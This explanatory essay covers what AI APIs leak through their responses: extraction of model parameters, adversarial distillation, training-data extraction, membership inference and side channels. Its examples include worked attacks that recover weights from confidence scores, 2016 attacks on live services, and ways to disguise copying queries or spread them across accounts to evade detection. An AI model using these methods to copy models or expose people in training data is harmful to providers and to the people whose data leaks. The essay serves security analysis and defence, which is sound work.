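# What an AI API Should Return: Usefulness Against Privacy and Extraction Risk

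## What an AI API returns and what can leak through it

Most people who use a large language model never have a copy of it. The model runs on computers that belong to its developer or a cloud company, and other programs send it requests and receive responses over the internet through an application programming interface (API). A hospital's note-taking tool, a bank's chat window and a student's script may all use the same hosted model. Customers avoid the cost of running it, and the provider keeps the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, on its own machines.

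An AI API does not return the model's parameters, but every response reveals some information about them because it is evidence of how the model behaves. Some responses also reveal information about people, either those whose writing went into the training data or those using the service at the same time.

Research on these leaks is young, and most of it is about attacks. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 120 studies of language models offered as services, 108 of them from 2023 or later. Of the 70 studies that attacked or measured such services, 45 included a real commercial one. Only 15 of the 50 defences were tested on one, so claims that a leak exists are usually better supported than claims that a leak has been fixed. The survey divides a service into five layers, from the supply of the model to the use of its output. The third layer is the interface,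 where the provider decides how much an outsider can observe.

### One request and its response

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for the company's main interface, lists 39 top-level fields in the object the API returns. Many of them repeat the request's settings or label the response with an identifier, a model name and the time. Fewer matter for leakage, and several of those count or describe tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models read and write.

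| What comes back | What it holds | What honest users do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer text | The words, code or structured data the model wrote | Read it, or let a program act on it |
| Token counts | Tokens read, written, reused from a cache and spent on hidden reasoning | Check the bill and plan the next request |
| Log-probabilities (optional) | How likely the model rated each token, with some alternatives | Judge how sure the model was and pass doubtful answers to a person |
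| Reasoning summary | A short account of the steps before the answer | Find out where a wrong answer went astray |
| Encrypted reasoning block | The full steps, in a form the user cannot read | Send it back so that the model can pick up where it stopped |
| Error or refusal | A code and a message | Repair the request or send it elsewhere |
| Timing of the stream | When each piece of the answer arrives, and how large it is | Show text on the screen while the model is still writing |

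Providers also sell embeddings, usually through a separate request. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and customers use embeddings to search and compare documents.

Before it writes each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The probability of token *i* with score *z*ᵢ is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over the whole vocabulary. The API reports the logarithm of this probability, so a log-probability of about −0.105 means the model gave the token a 90 per cent chance. For some models, OpenAI's API can return log-probabilities for up to 20 alternatives at each position. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave log-probabilities out of the request whenever the model reasons before answering. Reasoning cannot be switched off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those two models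 cannot return log-probabilities, but the smaller GPT-6 Luna can.

Three of the table's rows concern reasoning. Current models write out a step-by-step reasoning trace before the final answer, and the trace is often much longer than the answer. A sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. The customer sees the other 162 but pays for all 1,186. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a corresponding count of hidden tokens, which developers can use to track what the reasoning costs them.

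Neither company returns the trace in readable form. OpenAI offers a summary to customers who ask for one. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, customers can receive either a summary written by a second model or an empty field, which is the default on the company's recent models. Both companies can also return the full trace in encrypted form, because a model that stops halfway through a task to look something up needs its earlier reasoning to continue when the result arrives in a new request. The user's program sends the encrypted trace back with that request, and the server decrypts it. OpenAI's version is for customers who do not let the company store their conversations.

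Errors and timing can both reveal information. If a request tries to draw the hidden reasoning out as ordinary text, some of Anthropic's models may refuse, and the response can then carry the label "reasoning_extraction", from which the sender learns which rule the request triggered. Most services stream the answer piece by piece over an encrypted connection. *Whisper Leak* (2025) explains that encryption hides the words but leaves the size and timing of the packets visible to anyone watching the network. By default, OpenAI's streams include a field of random characters to even out those sizes. Customers who trust the network can turn it off, according to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*.

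### Four things that can leak

**The model's parameters.** Model extraction means using a model's responses to recover its parameters or to build a copy that behaves like it. For example, if a toy model multiplies its input by one secret number and adds another, two requests are enough to recover both numbers. If it returns 5 for an input of 0 and 8 for an input of 1, it must multiply by 3 and add 5. Real models have vastly more parameters and much more complex arithmetic, but the same principle applies to parts of them.

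Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two motives for copying a model. Some attackers want to use the model without paying to develop it. Others want to attack the original, because having a copy they can inspect makes it easier to find inputs that fool the model or to learn who was in its training data. Both harm the provider, and the second also harms people who rely on the original. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds that someone with a copy can retrain it for harmful purposes, free of the original service's access controls and usage limits.

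**Its capabilities.** A rival may not need the parameters if it can copy the model's skills through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company might send 50,000 customer questions to a large model, collect the answers, and train a small model on the pairs until it answers in much the same way.

Distillation is a legitimate method. Developers routinely distil their own large models into small ones that run on a phone or answer faster and more cheaply, and the owners of some openly released models license others to do the same. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, treats distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive licence (*Issue Brief*, 2026). Authorised student models can often learn from the teacher model's internal probabilities and activations as well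 as from its answers.

Adversarial distillation, as the Forum uses the term, usually relies only on outputs collected covertly or against the provider's terms. The provider loses part of its lead, but the Forum worries more about the risk to the public, because a student model can pick up the teacher model's skill at, for example, writing code, but little of its safety training. The Forum's members sell the teacher models, so they have a commercial reason to stress this danger. The mechanism is still plausible, because a student model learns from whatever examples its maker selects, and the maker may leave out refusals. The Forum also concedes that each technique it lists has benign uses. A request for a worked solution to a physics problem looks the same whether it comes from someone doing homework or a company building a training set, which is partly why the distillation campaigns of 2026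 were hard to police.

**Training data.** In training-data extraction, an attacker gets a model to output text that it memorised. An attacker who knows the opening of a document containing personal details may supply those words and receive the rest, including an e-mail address or a phone number. These attacks work better the more the attacker already knows, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST.

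Membership inference is a more limited attack, in which the attacker already has a record and tries to determine from the model's responses whether it was in the training data. This can be harmful by itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, proof that a person's record was in the training data would reveal that the person has the disease. The most common technique uses the fact that training reduces a model's error on the examples it sees, so an unusually small error on a record suggests that the record was in the training data. Confidence scores matter partly because they let an outsider estimate this error directly.

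Fraudsters want the personal details in training data. Auditors also have reason to probe it, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes membership inference as a tool for checking whether a developer trained on copyrighted or private text. A novelist who suspects that her book is in the training data has a fair claim to an answer. When training data leaks, it first harms the people who appear in it, most of whom never dealt with the provider.

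**The text of other users.** An attacker can sometimes learn about other users' text without sending the model a request. Someone on the same network can watch the packets of an encrypted conversation and try to guess its subject. Another customer can exploit the cache, which stores recent work so that the service can respond faster when two requests begin with the same words. If a guessed opening gets an unusually fast response, someone else has probably sent it recently. These leaks are called side channels because the information escapes through the way the response is delivered rather than through its content. Embeddings pose a related risk, since whoever stores them may be able to reconstruct something close to the original text.

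An eavesdropper, a business rival or a government might want this material. The victims are the service's customers, and people now ask these systems medical and legal questions. Customers can do little to protect themselves because the provider controls the cache and the stream.

### Exact copies and functional copies

An exact copy of a model has the same parameters as the original. A functional copy gives the same or similar answers but may be built quite differently.

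Responses alone can never single out an exact copy of an ordinary neural network. Jagielski and colleagues give the reason. Many networks consist of units that compute max(0, *wx*), where *w* is the weight on the input *x*, and then multiply the result by an outgoing weight *v*. Multiply *w* by any positive number *c* and divide *v* by *c*, and nothing changes in the output:

(*v*/*c*) · max(0, *cwx*) = *v* · max(0, *wx*)

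A unit with weights 2 and 3 behaves exactly like one with weights 4 and 1.5. Reordering the units or adding one that never fires also leaves the network's responses unchanged. Many different networks therefore give identical responses, and an attacker can at best find one of them. Researchers who report extracting parameters mean it in this sense, and for large language models they mean one part of the network.

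Below that ceiling, Jagielski and colleagues set out three grades of functional copy:

- A *functionally equivalent* copy agrees with the original on every possible input.
- A *high-fidelity* copy agrees with it as often as possible on inputs of some chosen kind, mistakes included.
- A *task-accuracy* copy only has to be right as often as the original. If the original takes huskies for wolves, a high-fidelity copy should do so too, and a task-accuracy copy is better off without the error.

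The first grade can require an impractical number of requests. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that return zero for all but a tiny fraction of inputs, which an attacker can find only by searching. If each input value has *p* possible settings, a network 3*k* units wide can require on the order of *p*ᵏ requests. With the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image and a network just 12 units wide, that is over four billion. Real networks need not resemble this worst case, and the same researchers did recover a working equivalent of a two-layer network from its outputs, though they needed those outputs to many decimal places.

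The second grade is also hard to reach because training involves chance, so even a developer who repeats the process gets a different model each time. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copier had all of the original's training data and settings, and the best replica reached 93.4 per cent fidelity.

Task accuracy is the easiest of the three to copy, and it is the one a commercial rival cares about. For language models, copying it takes only text. Zhou and colleagues repeat an early finding that students trained this way pick up a teacher's style but little of its ability, but that result comes from much weaker models and is poor evidence about students trained on today's. Copying a model's parameters and copying its behaviour call for different precautions. The attacks that recovered parameters of commercial language models used log-probabilities,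 or a setting that let users adjust the model's scores, and providers could restrict both. A functional copy is trained on the answers, which a provider must return to have a product, so no useful API can keep its model's behaviour secret.

Restrictions can also make an API less useful. Vassilev and colleagues list limiting the returned probabilities as a possible defence, but warn that this may get in the way of good uses, as it would for the programmer who wanted to know which answers to double-check. A provider therefore has to check each field in the response to see whether the product needs it and what it reveals that the other fields don't.

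## Why a useful API cannot keep its model's behaviour secret

Every response from an AI API is an example of how the model behaves. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant learns what the model does with that application, and no later security measure can make that secret again. Someone who collects enough examples can start to predict responses they have not seen. The number of examples and the amount of computing they need depend on the model.

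### From a table of answers to a copy

Suppose a model reads a form with 20 yes-or-no boxes and returns "approve" or "reject". There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to fill in the form. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) gives Amazon's price at the time as $0.0001 per online prediction. At that price, anyone could submit every possible form for about $105 and record the responses in a table, which would give the same answer as the model for every form.

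Anyone copying a language model has to query it with a sample of prompts and generalise from the responses, because there are too many possible prompts to record the response to each one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens.

Suppose the copier knows that the hidden model is one of a million candidates. They ask the API random questions and discard every candidate that disagrees with its answers. If a candidate differs from the hidden model on 1 per cent of questions, the chance that it agrees on 2,000 random ones is 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Even if every other candidate differed by that much or more, the chance of any surviving would be below one in 500. The hidden model always survives, so at least one candidate remains, and any that remain are very likely to match it on at least 99 per cent of questions.

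Real families of models are infinite because their parameters vary continuously, so learning theory uses a measure of the family's flexibility instead of the number of candidates. One such measure, the pseudo-dimension, is the largest number of inputs at which members of the family can go above or below chosen thresholds in every combination. Straight lines on a graph have a pseudo-dimension of 2 because they can pass above or below two points in all four combinations, but not three points in all eight.

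Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, use this measure to state the general result. Their copier receives a model's responses to *N* randomly drawn inputs and picks the best-fitting model from a family with pseudo-dimension *d*. The family must contain the original model, and outputs must lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error of the copy is then at most

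*C* · √((*d* + log(1/δ)) / *N*)

where *C* is a constant whose value they leave open.

The proof uses a standard theorem about sampling. For every model in the family at once, the error on the sample and the error on new inputs differ by at most the expression above. The original model fits its own responses perfectly, so the best-fitting model must also have zero error on the sample. Its error on new inputs therefore cannot exceed that expression.

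For example, if *C* is 1, *d* is 10,000 and we ignore the small δ term, the error bound after a million responses is √(10,000/1,000,000), or 0.1. After a hundred million it is 0.01, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many queries. Copying takes fewer queries when the model only answers yes or no. Cheng and colleagues note that the number of queries then grows roughly in proportion to the accuracy, so ten times the accuracy takes a little over ten times as many.

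Cheng and colleagues wrote about models that people download and run with the owner's permission for each query. The result also holds for an API, because the copier in this proof uses only inputs and outputs. They conclude that perfect protection is impossible against someone with unlimited queries and computing power, and that owners have to limit how many answers they give out.

The theorem covers only average error on the kind of inputs the copier sampled, so a copy can still be wrong about rare ones. The bound is also too loose to be of practical use for the largest models. If *d* were a trillion, reducing the error to 0.1 would require 100 trillion responses by the same arithmetic. Neural networks usually learn from far fewer examples than such bounds require, so the theorem shows that copying works eventually but is a poor guide to how many responses it takes.

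### Chosen questions and wrong answers

A copier who chooses questions can do much better than one who draws them at random. Suppose a model approves every applicant whose credit score is above some cut-off between 0 and 1,000. A copier who asks about 500, then 250 or 750, and keeps halving the range will find the cut-off in ten questions, while random questions would take about a thousand. Machine-learning researchers call this active learning, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that any active-learning method in which the learner makes up its own questions can also be used to extract a model.

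The provider might try to spoil the copier's data by giving some wrong answers at random. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this fails if every question still gets the right answer more than half the time, because the copier can repeat each question and take the majority answer. They tested this on a simple classifier with 64 inputs that returned only yes or no. Without any defence, 900 queries costing $0.09 recovered its dividing line almost exactly. When the server gave the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, the copier needed 36,546 queries, costing $3.65. Few customers would pay for a service that is wrong this often, and even this error rate did not stop the copier.

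A more sophisticated defence, which varied the errors from question to question, defeated the active-learning methods but not an ordinary method that learned from random examples. The researchers concluded that a provider may have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction. It is less clear how much accuracy a provider must give up for a given level of protection. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) proposes a curve for comparing what the copier gains with how much usefulness honest users keep, and lists finding general mathematical bounds on that curve as an open problem.

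### Functions that nobody can predict

The argument so far covers only the number of queries and leaves out the work of finding a model that fits the answers, which can be impossible in practice. *Pseudorandom Functions* (Bogdanov and Rosen, 2017) quotes a challenge from Alan Turing. He had written a small program for a computer in Manchester that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for numbers they had not tried.

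Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali made the idea precise in 1984 by defining the pseudorandom function, as Bogdanov and Rosen recount. Anyone with the secret key can compute such a function quickly, but without the key, no efficient program can tell the function's outputs from random ones, even on inputs it chooses. It therefore cannot predict the output for a new input. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes that they do.

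Pseudorandom functions are consistent with the learning theorem. With a 128-bit key and 128-bit answers, two answers almost always contain enough information to identify the key. But a computer testing a trillion keys per second would need about ten billion billion years to try all 2¹²⁸ of them. If a chatbot were this hard to learn, its provider could sell answers for ever without anyone learning to imitate it.

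A chatbot is very unlikely to be as hard to learn from examples as a pseudorandom function, because its developer made it by training on examples. Training adjusts the parameters little by little to fit the examples, and produces a useful model only if the patterns in them carry over to new cases. If no efficient method could learn the behaviour from examples, the developer's method would have failed too. A copier can use much the same method, and can also choose the questions. Customers also want predictable patterns. They expect a reworded question to get much the same answer, whereas changing one digit of a pseudorandom function's input changes its output completely.

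Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts instead of supplying the right answers. This makes the comparison with a copier less exact, but the difference probably favours the copier, who receives successful answers without searching for them.

The argument suggests that a copier can learn a model's skills, but the cost may approach the developer's own. Quirks that arise by chance in training may also be harder to copy. A developer could also build a pseudorandom function into a model, for example to make it react to secret passwords, and no copier would find it by asking questions. But customers would never use that addition, and the behaviour they pay for would be as easy to copy as before.

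In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) try to prove the intuition that language models are learnable. A model's scores can be arranged in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every pairing of a continuation with a candidate next token. Each cell holds the model's score for that candidate after that beginning and continuation. The model has logit rank *d* if every row is a weighted sum of the same *d* rows. If the rank is 2, a copier who knows two suitable rows can work out any other row from two well-chosen cells.

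They prove that an efficient algorithm can learn any model that comes close enough to this pattern. The number of queries and the computing time grow only as a fixed power of the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. The algorithm needs to choose its queries, because even models of rank 2 can contain a problem that researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm can solve from random samples.

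Real models fit the pattern only loosely. When Golowich and colleagues measured OLMo2-1b, a small open language model, the error of the best rank-*d* approximation fell roughly as *d*^(−0.1). At that rate, halving the error takes a rank about a thousand times as large. The theorem requires the error to fall much faster. The algorithm also needs the score of every token in the vocabulary, but OpenAI's API returns at most 20 alternatives. A simplified version did learn from Tinystories-8M, a very small model, and generated readable but odd sentences, such as one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

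In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) had already proved a similar result for a simpler family of models, but Golowich and colleagues consider that family too simple to produce meaningful language. Neither theorem rules out a commercial model that is hard to learn. Companies' routine distillation of their own models is better evidence that commercial models can be learned, since distillation would be impossible if the models' answers were as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function's.

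### Watching for suspicious queries

A provider that cannot stop people from training a copy of its model on its answers can try to detect them. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence of this kind for image classifiers. It scores each query by how typical it is of its class, because a copy learns most from typical examples, and keeps a running total for each class. Once the total passes a threshold, the server distorts its confidence scores so that training on them makes the copy worse. In the paper's experiments, the defence beat earlier ones with a relatively small loss of accuracy.

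Defences like this assume that a copier's queries look different from a customer's. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) shows that a copier can sometimes disguise them. The method depends on a puzzle called learning parity with noise, in which the solver must find a secret set of positions in a string of bits. For each of many random strings, the solver is told whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but some of the answers are wrong. Simple algebra would reveal the positions if every answer were right, but cryptographers know of no efficient method that works despite the errors.

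Canetti and Karchmer use the puzzle to hide each real question behind a mask that looks random to anyone who cannot solve the puzzle. The copier made the masks, so they can account for them when reading the answers. The method works for models that a small decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no tests) can compute. An observer with realistic computing power who sees every question and answer learns no more than they would from random examples.

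In 2023, Karchmer extended this to every efficient defence that judges customers only by the pattern of their queries. A good defence should let honest customers use the model freely and also catch copiers. Karchmer proved that, for models computable by small decision trees, any defence of this kind that meets even a basic version of the first requirement must fail the second. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard even for algorithms whose running time grows much faster than any polynomial.

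The result does not transfer directly to chatbots. The disguised queries look like random bits, which hides them only if honest queries look like that too. Prompts are sentences, and disguising a question as an unrelated but natural sentence is a different problem. The theorem also doesn't cover defences that use other evidence, such as payment details or signs that one person controls many accounts. However, someone copying a language model often doesn't need to disguise their queries, because they can ask the same things customers ask.

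### Accurate answers about people

A chatbot can be useful without revealing whether any one patient was in its training data, so a provider can hope to protect personal data better than it can protect the model's behaviour. But answers that each look harmless can reveal personal data when combined. If a hospital's system reports that 41 patients in a study have HIV, and that 40 do when Ann is left out, the two totals reveal that Ann has HIV.

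*Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) models a database that holds one secret bit for each of *n* people, such as whether they have a disease. An attacker names any group of these people and receives the number of ones in it, with some error added to protect privacy.

Suppose that no answer is off by more than *E*, and that the attacker asks about every possible group. The attacker then finds any imaginary database whose totals are all within *E* of the answers. The people who have a 1 in the real database and a 0 in the imaginary one form one of these groups. Its total is the size of the group in the real database and zero in the imaginary one. Both totals are within *E* of the same answer, so the group has at most 2*E* members. The same holds for people with the reverse, so the two databases differ on at most 4*E* people. With 10,000 patients and answers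 that are never off by more than 100, the attacker gets at least 9,600 patients right.

Nobody could ask about every group that can be formed from 10,000 people, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. Dinur and Nissim's main result is that on the order of *n*(log *n*)² random questions are enough to reconstruct nearly all of a database of *n* people, if the errors stay well below √*n*, which is 100 in this example. This is true whatever kind of random error the system adds.

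The theorem applies to a chatbot that answers statistical questions from a company's private records. It does not apply directly to a trained model, because a trained model is not a table of totals. Dwork and Naor's *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* notes that releasing nothing, or only random noise, trivially protects privacy, so a definition of privacy needs a definition of usefulness beside it.

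Differential privacy is the standard way to limit the damage. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, explains that it addresses a problem that remains even when an organisation fully controls who sees its data and what they use it for. A randomised process *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record and any set *S* of possible outputs,

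Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Here ε limits how much one record can change the chance of an output, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, adding Ann's record can raise an output's chance from 10 per cent to at most 11.1 per cent. Anyone who sees the output therefore learns very little about whether Ann was in the data, whatever else they know about her.

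If each answer has a loss of ε, the losses add up to at most *k*ε over *k* answers. A hundred answers at 0.1 each make a total of 10, and since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, that guarantee is nearly worthless. For many small losses, a more careful calculation gives a total that grows roughly with √*k*, but δ is slightly larger. For 10,000 answers at 0.01 each, simple addition gives 100, while the careful calculation gives about 6.3 and adds one in a million to δ. A provider that adds noise to each answer still has to limit the total loss and stop answering when customers reach that limit.

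The other option is to add the noise during training. This fixes the total privacy loss before the API opens, and queries do not increase it because they only use a model that is already differentially private. This is more practical for a public API with millions of users, though the noise usually makes the model less accurate.

Differential privacy protects individual records, so it does not hide facts about the whole population. If a medical model learns that smoking causes cancer, people can draw conclusions about a smoker who was never in the data. Protection also weakens for information that appears in many records. If the developer counted each document as a separate record, a phone number that occurs in 500 documents could have a privacy loss 500 times as large as one that occurs once.

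Differential privacy does not hide the model's function. A rival can distil a differentially private model as effectively as any other model that answers equally well. A student model trained only on the private model's answers inherits the privacy guarantee, which protects the people in the original data but does not help the provider.

### What security can promise

In the US standards agency's catalogue of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues treat security as a matter of risk, which depends on how exposed a system is and how severe the harm would be. They describe widely used mitigations and their limitations, and list theoretical limits and trade-offs between the qualities of a trustworthy system among the field's main challenges. They don't say how much risk is acceptable, because that depends too much on the application. A provider has to decide that for itself. It can then try to raise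 the cost of copying, the time copying takes and the chance of catching the copier, and to limit how much personal data can leak.

Raising the cost of copying a model matters most when that cost is already high. Random errors made the attack on the small classifier about 40 times as expensive, but it still cost less than $4. The same 40-fold increase could deter a rival who expected to spend a million dollars. Prices, account checks and computing puzzles for heavy users also raise the cost, without making the answers worse.

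Query limits delay extraction. At 10,000 queries a day, one account would need 27 years to collect 100 million responses, but a thousand accounts would need ten days. How well a limit works therefore depends on how well the provider can tell which accounts belong together. Even a delay of a few months helps, since a newer model may have replaced the one under attack by then.

A provider can detect copying while it happens or afterwards. To detect it afterwards, the provider can plant secret question-and-answer pairs in its model and later look for them in a rival's product. Chen and colleagues point out that the copier may already have profited by then, and that the provider cannot test a copy that the copier keeps private.

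A provider can prove a limit only on what the API reveals about personal data. With differential privacy, it can state in advance how much any one record can affect what users see, however clever the attacker is. The strength of this guarantee depends on the chosen ε and δ, and it covers only the data the provider included in the calculation.

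## Confidence scores from the prediction services of 2016

In 2016, a company with no machine-learning staff could upload a table of data to Amazon, Google, Microsoft or the smaller firm BigML, and the service would train a model to predict one of the columns. A lender might upload its past loans and get a model that predicted which new applicants would default. The model stayed on the service's computers, and the lender's programs queried it through an API. Google and BigML also let customers charge others to use their models. Google's minimum price was $0.50 for 1,000 predictions.

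In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that anyone with access to a prediction service's model could often copy it exactly, sometimes for a few cents. Their most successful attacks used the confidence scores that came with each prediction. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, and told the companies running the services about the problem in February 2016.

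### Why the services returned scores

A confidence score is the probability that a model assigns to an answer. Customers often need the score as well as the answer. A bank's fraud team that can check only 200 of the day's 10,000 payments needs to know which are the most suspicious, and yes-or-no answers don't rank them. A lender can use the score to set a price, since a 2 per cent chance of losing a $5,000 loan is an expected loss of $100. A hospital that screens for cancer may want to follow up every patient with a score above 5 per cent, although the model would label most of them "healthy".

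The scores were far more precise than such uses require. BigML gave them to five decimal places and Amazon to 16 significant digits. Of the five services that Tramèr and colleagues reviewed, only PredictionIO returned no scores.

### Solving for the weights

Amazon's models used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability. With two inputs, the formula is

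*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

Anyone who knows *p* can compute *s* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so each exact score gives one linear equation in the unknown weights.

Suppose the secret weights are 0.8 and −1.5 and the constant is 0.4. The copier sends three queries:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Score returned | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.598688 | 0.4 | *b* = 0.4 |
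| 1 | 0 | 0.768525 | 1.2 | *w*₁ + *b* = 1.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.249740 | −1.1 | *w*₂ + *b* = −1.1 |

Subtracting 0.4 from the last two results gives 0.8 and −1.5. The copier can now calculate the score for any other input without paying for it. For inputs of 2 and 1, for example, the sum is 0.5 and the score is 0.622459.

A model with *n* inputs has *n* weights and one constant, so *n* + 1 queries are enough to copy it. The amount of training data makes no difference, so if a lender trained a 20-input model on a million loans, a copier would still need only 21 queries. On six models with two possible answers, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one in a billion.

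A neural network's scores also give equations, but these are not linear, so the researchers approximated a solution by training a copy to match the scores. For small networks with one layer of 20 hidden units, copies made with an average of 5,410 queries agreed with the original on more than 99.9 per cent of tested inputs.

### Mapping a decision tree

BigML let customers charge others for using their models only if the models were decision trees. A tree puts each input through a series of tests, and all inputs that reach the same end point get the same label and score. Because the score doesn't change smoothly with the inputs, an attacker can't recover the tree by solving equations.

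The copier can instead use the score to recognise the end point. Suppose two applicants differ only in income, and the one earning $50,000 gets "default, 0.87312" while the one earning $30,000 gets "default, 0.64190". The tree must contain a test on income somewhere between the two, and the copier can find it by repeatedly halving the gap. Doing this for each input reveals all the tests that lead to one end point and gives the copier new queries that lead to others.

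The method can miss a test in the tree if two end points share a label and score. BigML reduced this problem for a copier by accepting queries with blank fields. When a test needed a missing value, the service stopped there and returned the score for that point, along with a list of the fields involved. A copier could start with an empty query and map the tree from the top. For a tree with 318 end points, built from tax data, this cut the attack from 101,057 queries to 29,609.

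Tramèr and colleagues then ran their attacks on the live services:

| Service | What the model predicted | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Which digit someone had written | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Whether a person had a high income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Whether a borrower was a credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | How people like their steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

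All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The Amazon attacks cost $0.07 and $0.15, and the BigML price would depend on the fee the model's owner set. Waiting for responses took up most of the time.

Copying the income model took an extra step because Amazon's service first sorted numbers into ranges that each held an equal share of the training records. The attacker had to find the edges of those ranges, which also revealed how the private training data were distributed.

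A copy of a model can also expose people in the original's training data. An earlier attack could reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in a face-recognition model's training data, but it needed about 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries and then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy. Confidence scores also make membership inference easier.

### How much information a response can hold

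A label chosen from ten possibilities can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Ten scores stored as 32-bit numbers can carry up to 320. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, use a scale of five levels of output, which works out as follows for ten classes:

| What the API returns | Upper limit per response |
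|---|---|
| The label only | 3.3 bits |
| The label and its score | 35 bits |
| The three likeliest labels and their scores | 105 bits |
| All ten scores | 320 bits |
| The ten raw scores, before conversion to probabilities | 320 bits |

A real response with ten probabilities gives less information than ten independent numbers would, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the tenth follows from the other nine. A response that someone copying the model could have predicted gives them almost no new information. Raw scores reveal slightly more than probabilities, because adding the same number to all ten scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities can't show whether it was added.

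These limits set a minimum number of queries for an exact copy. Amazon's digit model had 650 parameters, or 20,800 bits if each was a 32-bit number. Recovering that many arbitrary bits would take at least 65 responses with all ten scores, or at least about 6,300 labels. The actual attack with scores used 650 queries. A label-only attack on the same kind of model used 65,000 and produced a very close but not exact copy.

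### Rounding the scores or leaving them out

If the service in the worked example rounds its scores to two decimal places, the copier receives 0.60, 0.77 and 0.25. The same arithmetic then gives weights of 0.80 and −1.50 and a constant of 0.41, all still almost correct. Rounding to one decimal place causes larger errors, with weights of 0.98 and −1.79, but the copier can reduce these errors by sending more queries.

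Tramèr and colleagues found much the same for logistic regression with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one that used only labels. Decision trees were more sensitive to rounding, because it gives different end points the same score. Rounding to three or four places severely weakened the attack on most of the trees that predicted a label. For trees that predicted a quantity, such as a price, rounding the confidence scores did not help because the prediction itself identified the end point.

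If the service withholds the scores, the copier can still find the boundary between the two labels. In the worked example, the label changes where the score passes 0.5, along the line 0.8*x*₁ − 1.5*x*₂ + 0.4 = 0. If *x*₂ is 0, it changes at *x*₁ = −0.5, and if *x*₂ is 1, it changes at *x*₁ = 1.375. These two points determine the line. Each query halves the search range, so finding a point to within a millionth of that range takes about 20 queries, and the copier needs about 40 in total instead of three.

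Even then, the copier can't recover the scores, because doubling the weights and the constant would change every score except 0.5 but leave every label the same. Withholding the scores therefore protects them, and a rival who wants to sell scores has to estimate them some other way.

The average number of queries rose sharply when Tramèr and colleagues used only labels:

| Model | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only |
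|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 2,050 |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 |

The label-only copies of the neural networks were also slightly worse, agreeing with the originals on about 99 per cent of test inputs. But at Amazon's price, the most expensive of these attacks would cost less than $11.

This is why the researchers concluded that a minimal API slows extraction but doesn't prevent it. They doubted that copying a neural network from labels would cost less than paying for predictions as an ordinary customer. But some attackers don't care about the fees. A criminal trying to get malicious traffic past an intrusion detector may willingly pay 100 times as much for a copy to practise on.

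### Recovering neural networks exactly

The neural-network copies of 2016 were approximations. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) set out to recover the parameters almost exactly, treating the task like breaking a cipher. With both ciphers and neural networks, the attacker chooses inputs, sees the outputs and works out the secret numbers that turn one into the other. Cryptographers took decades to learn how to build ciphers that resist this, but people who design neural networks mainly want them to be accurate.

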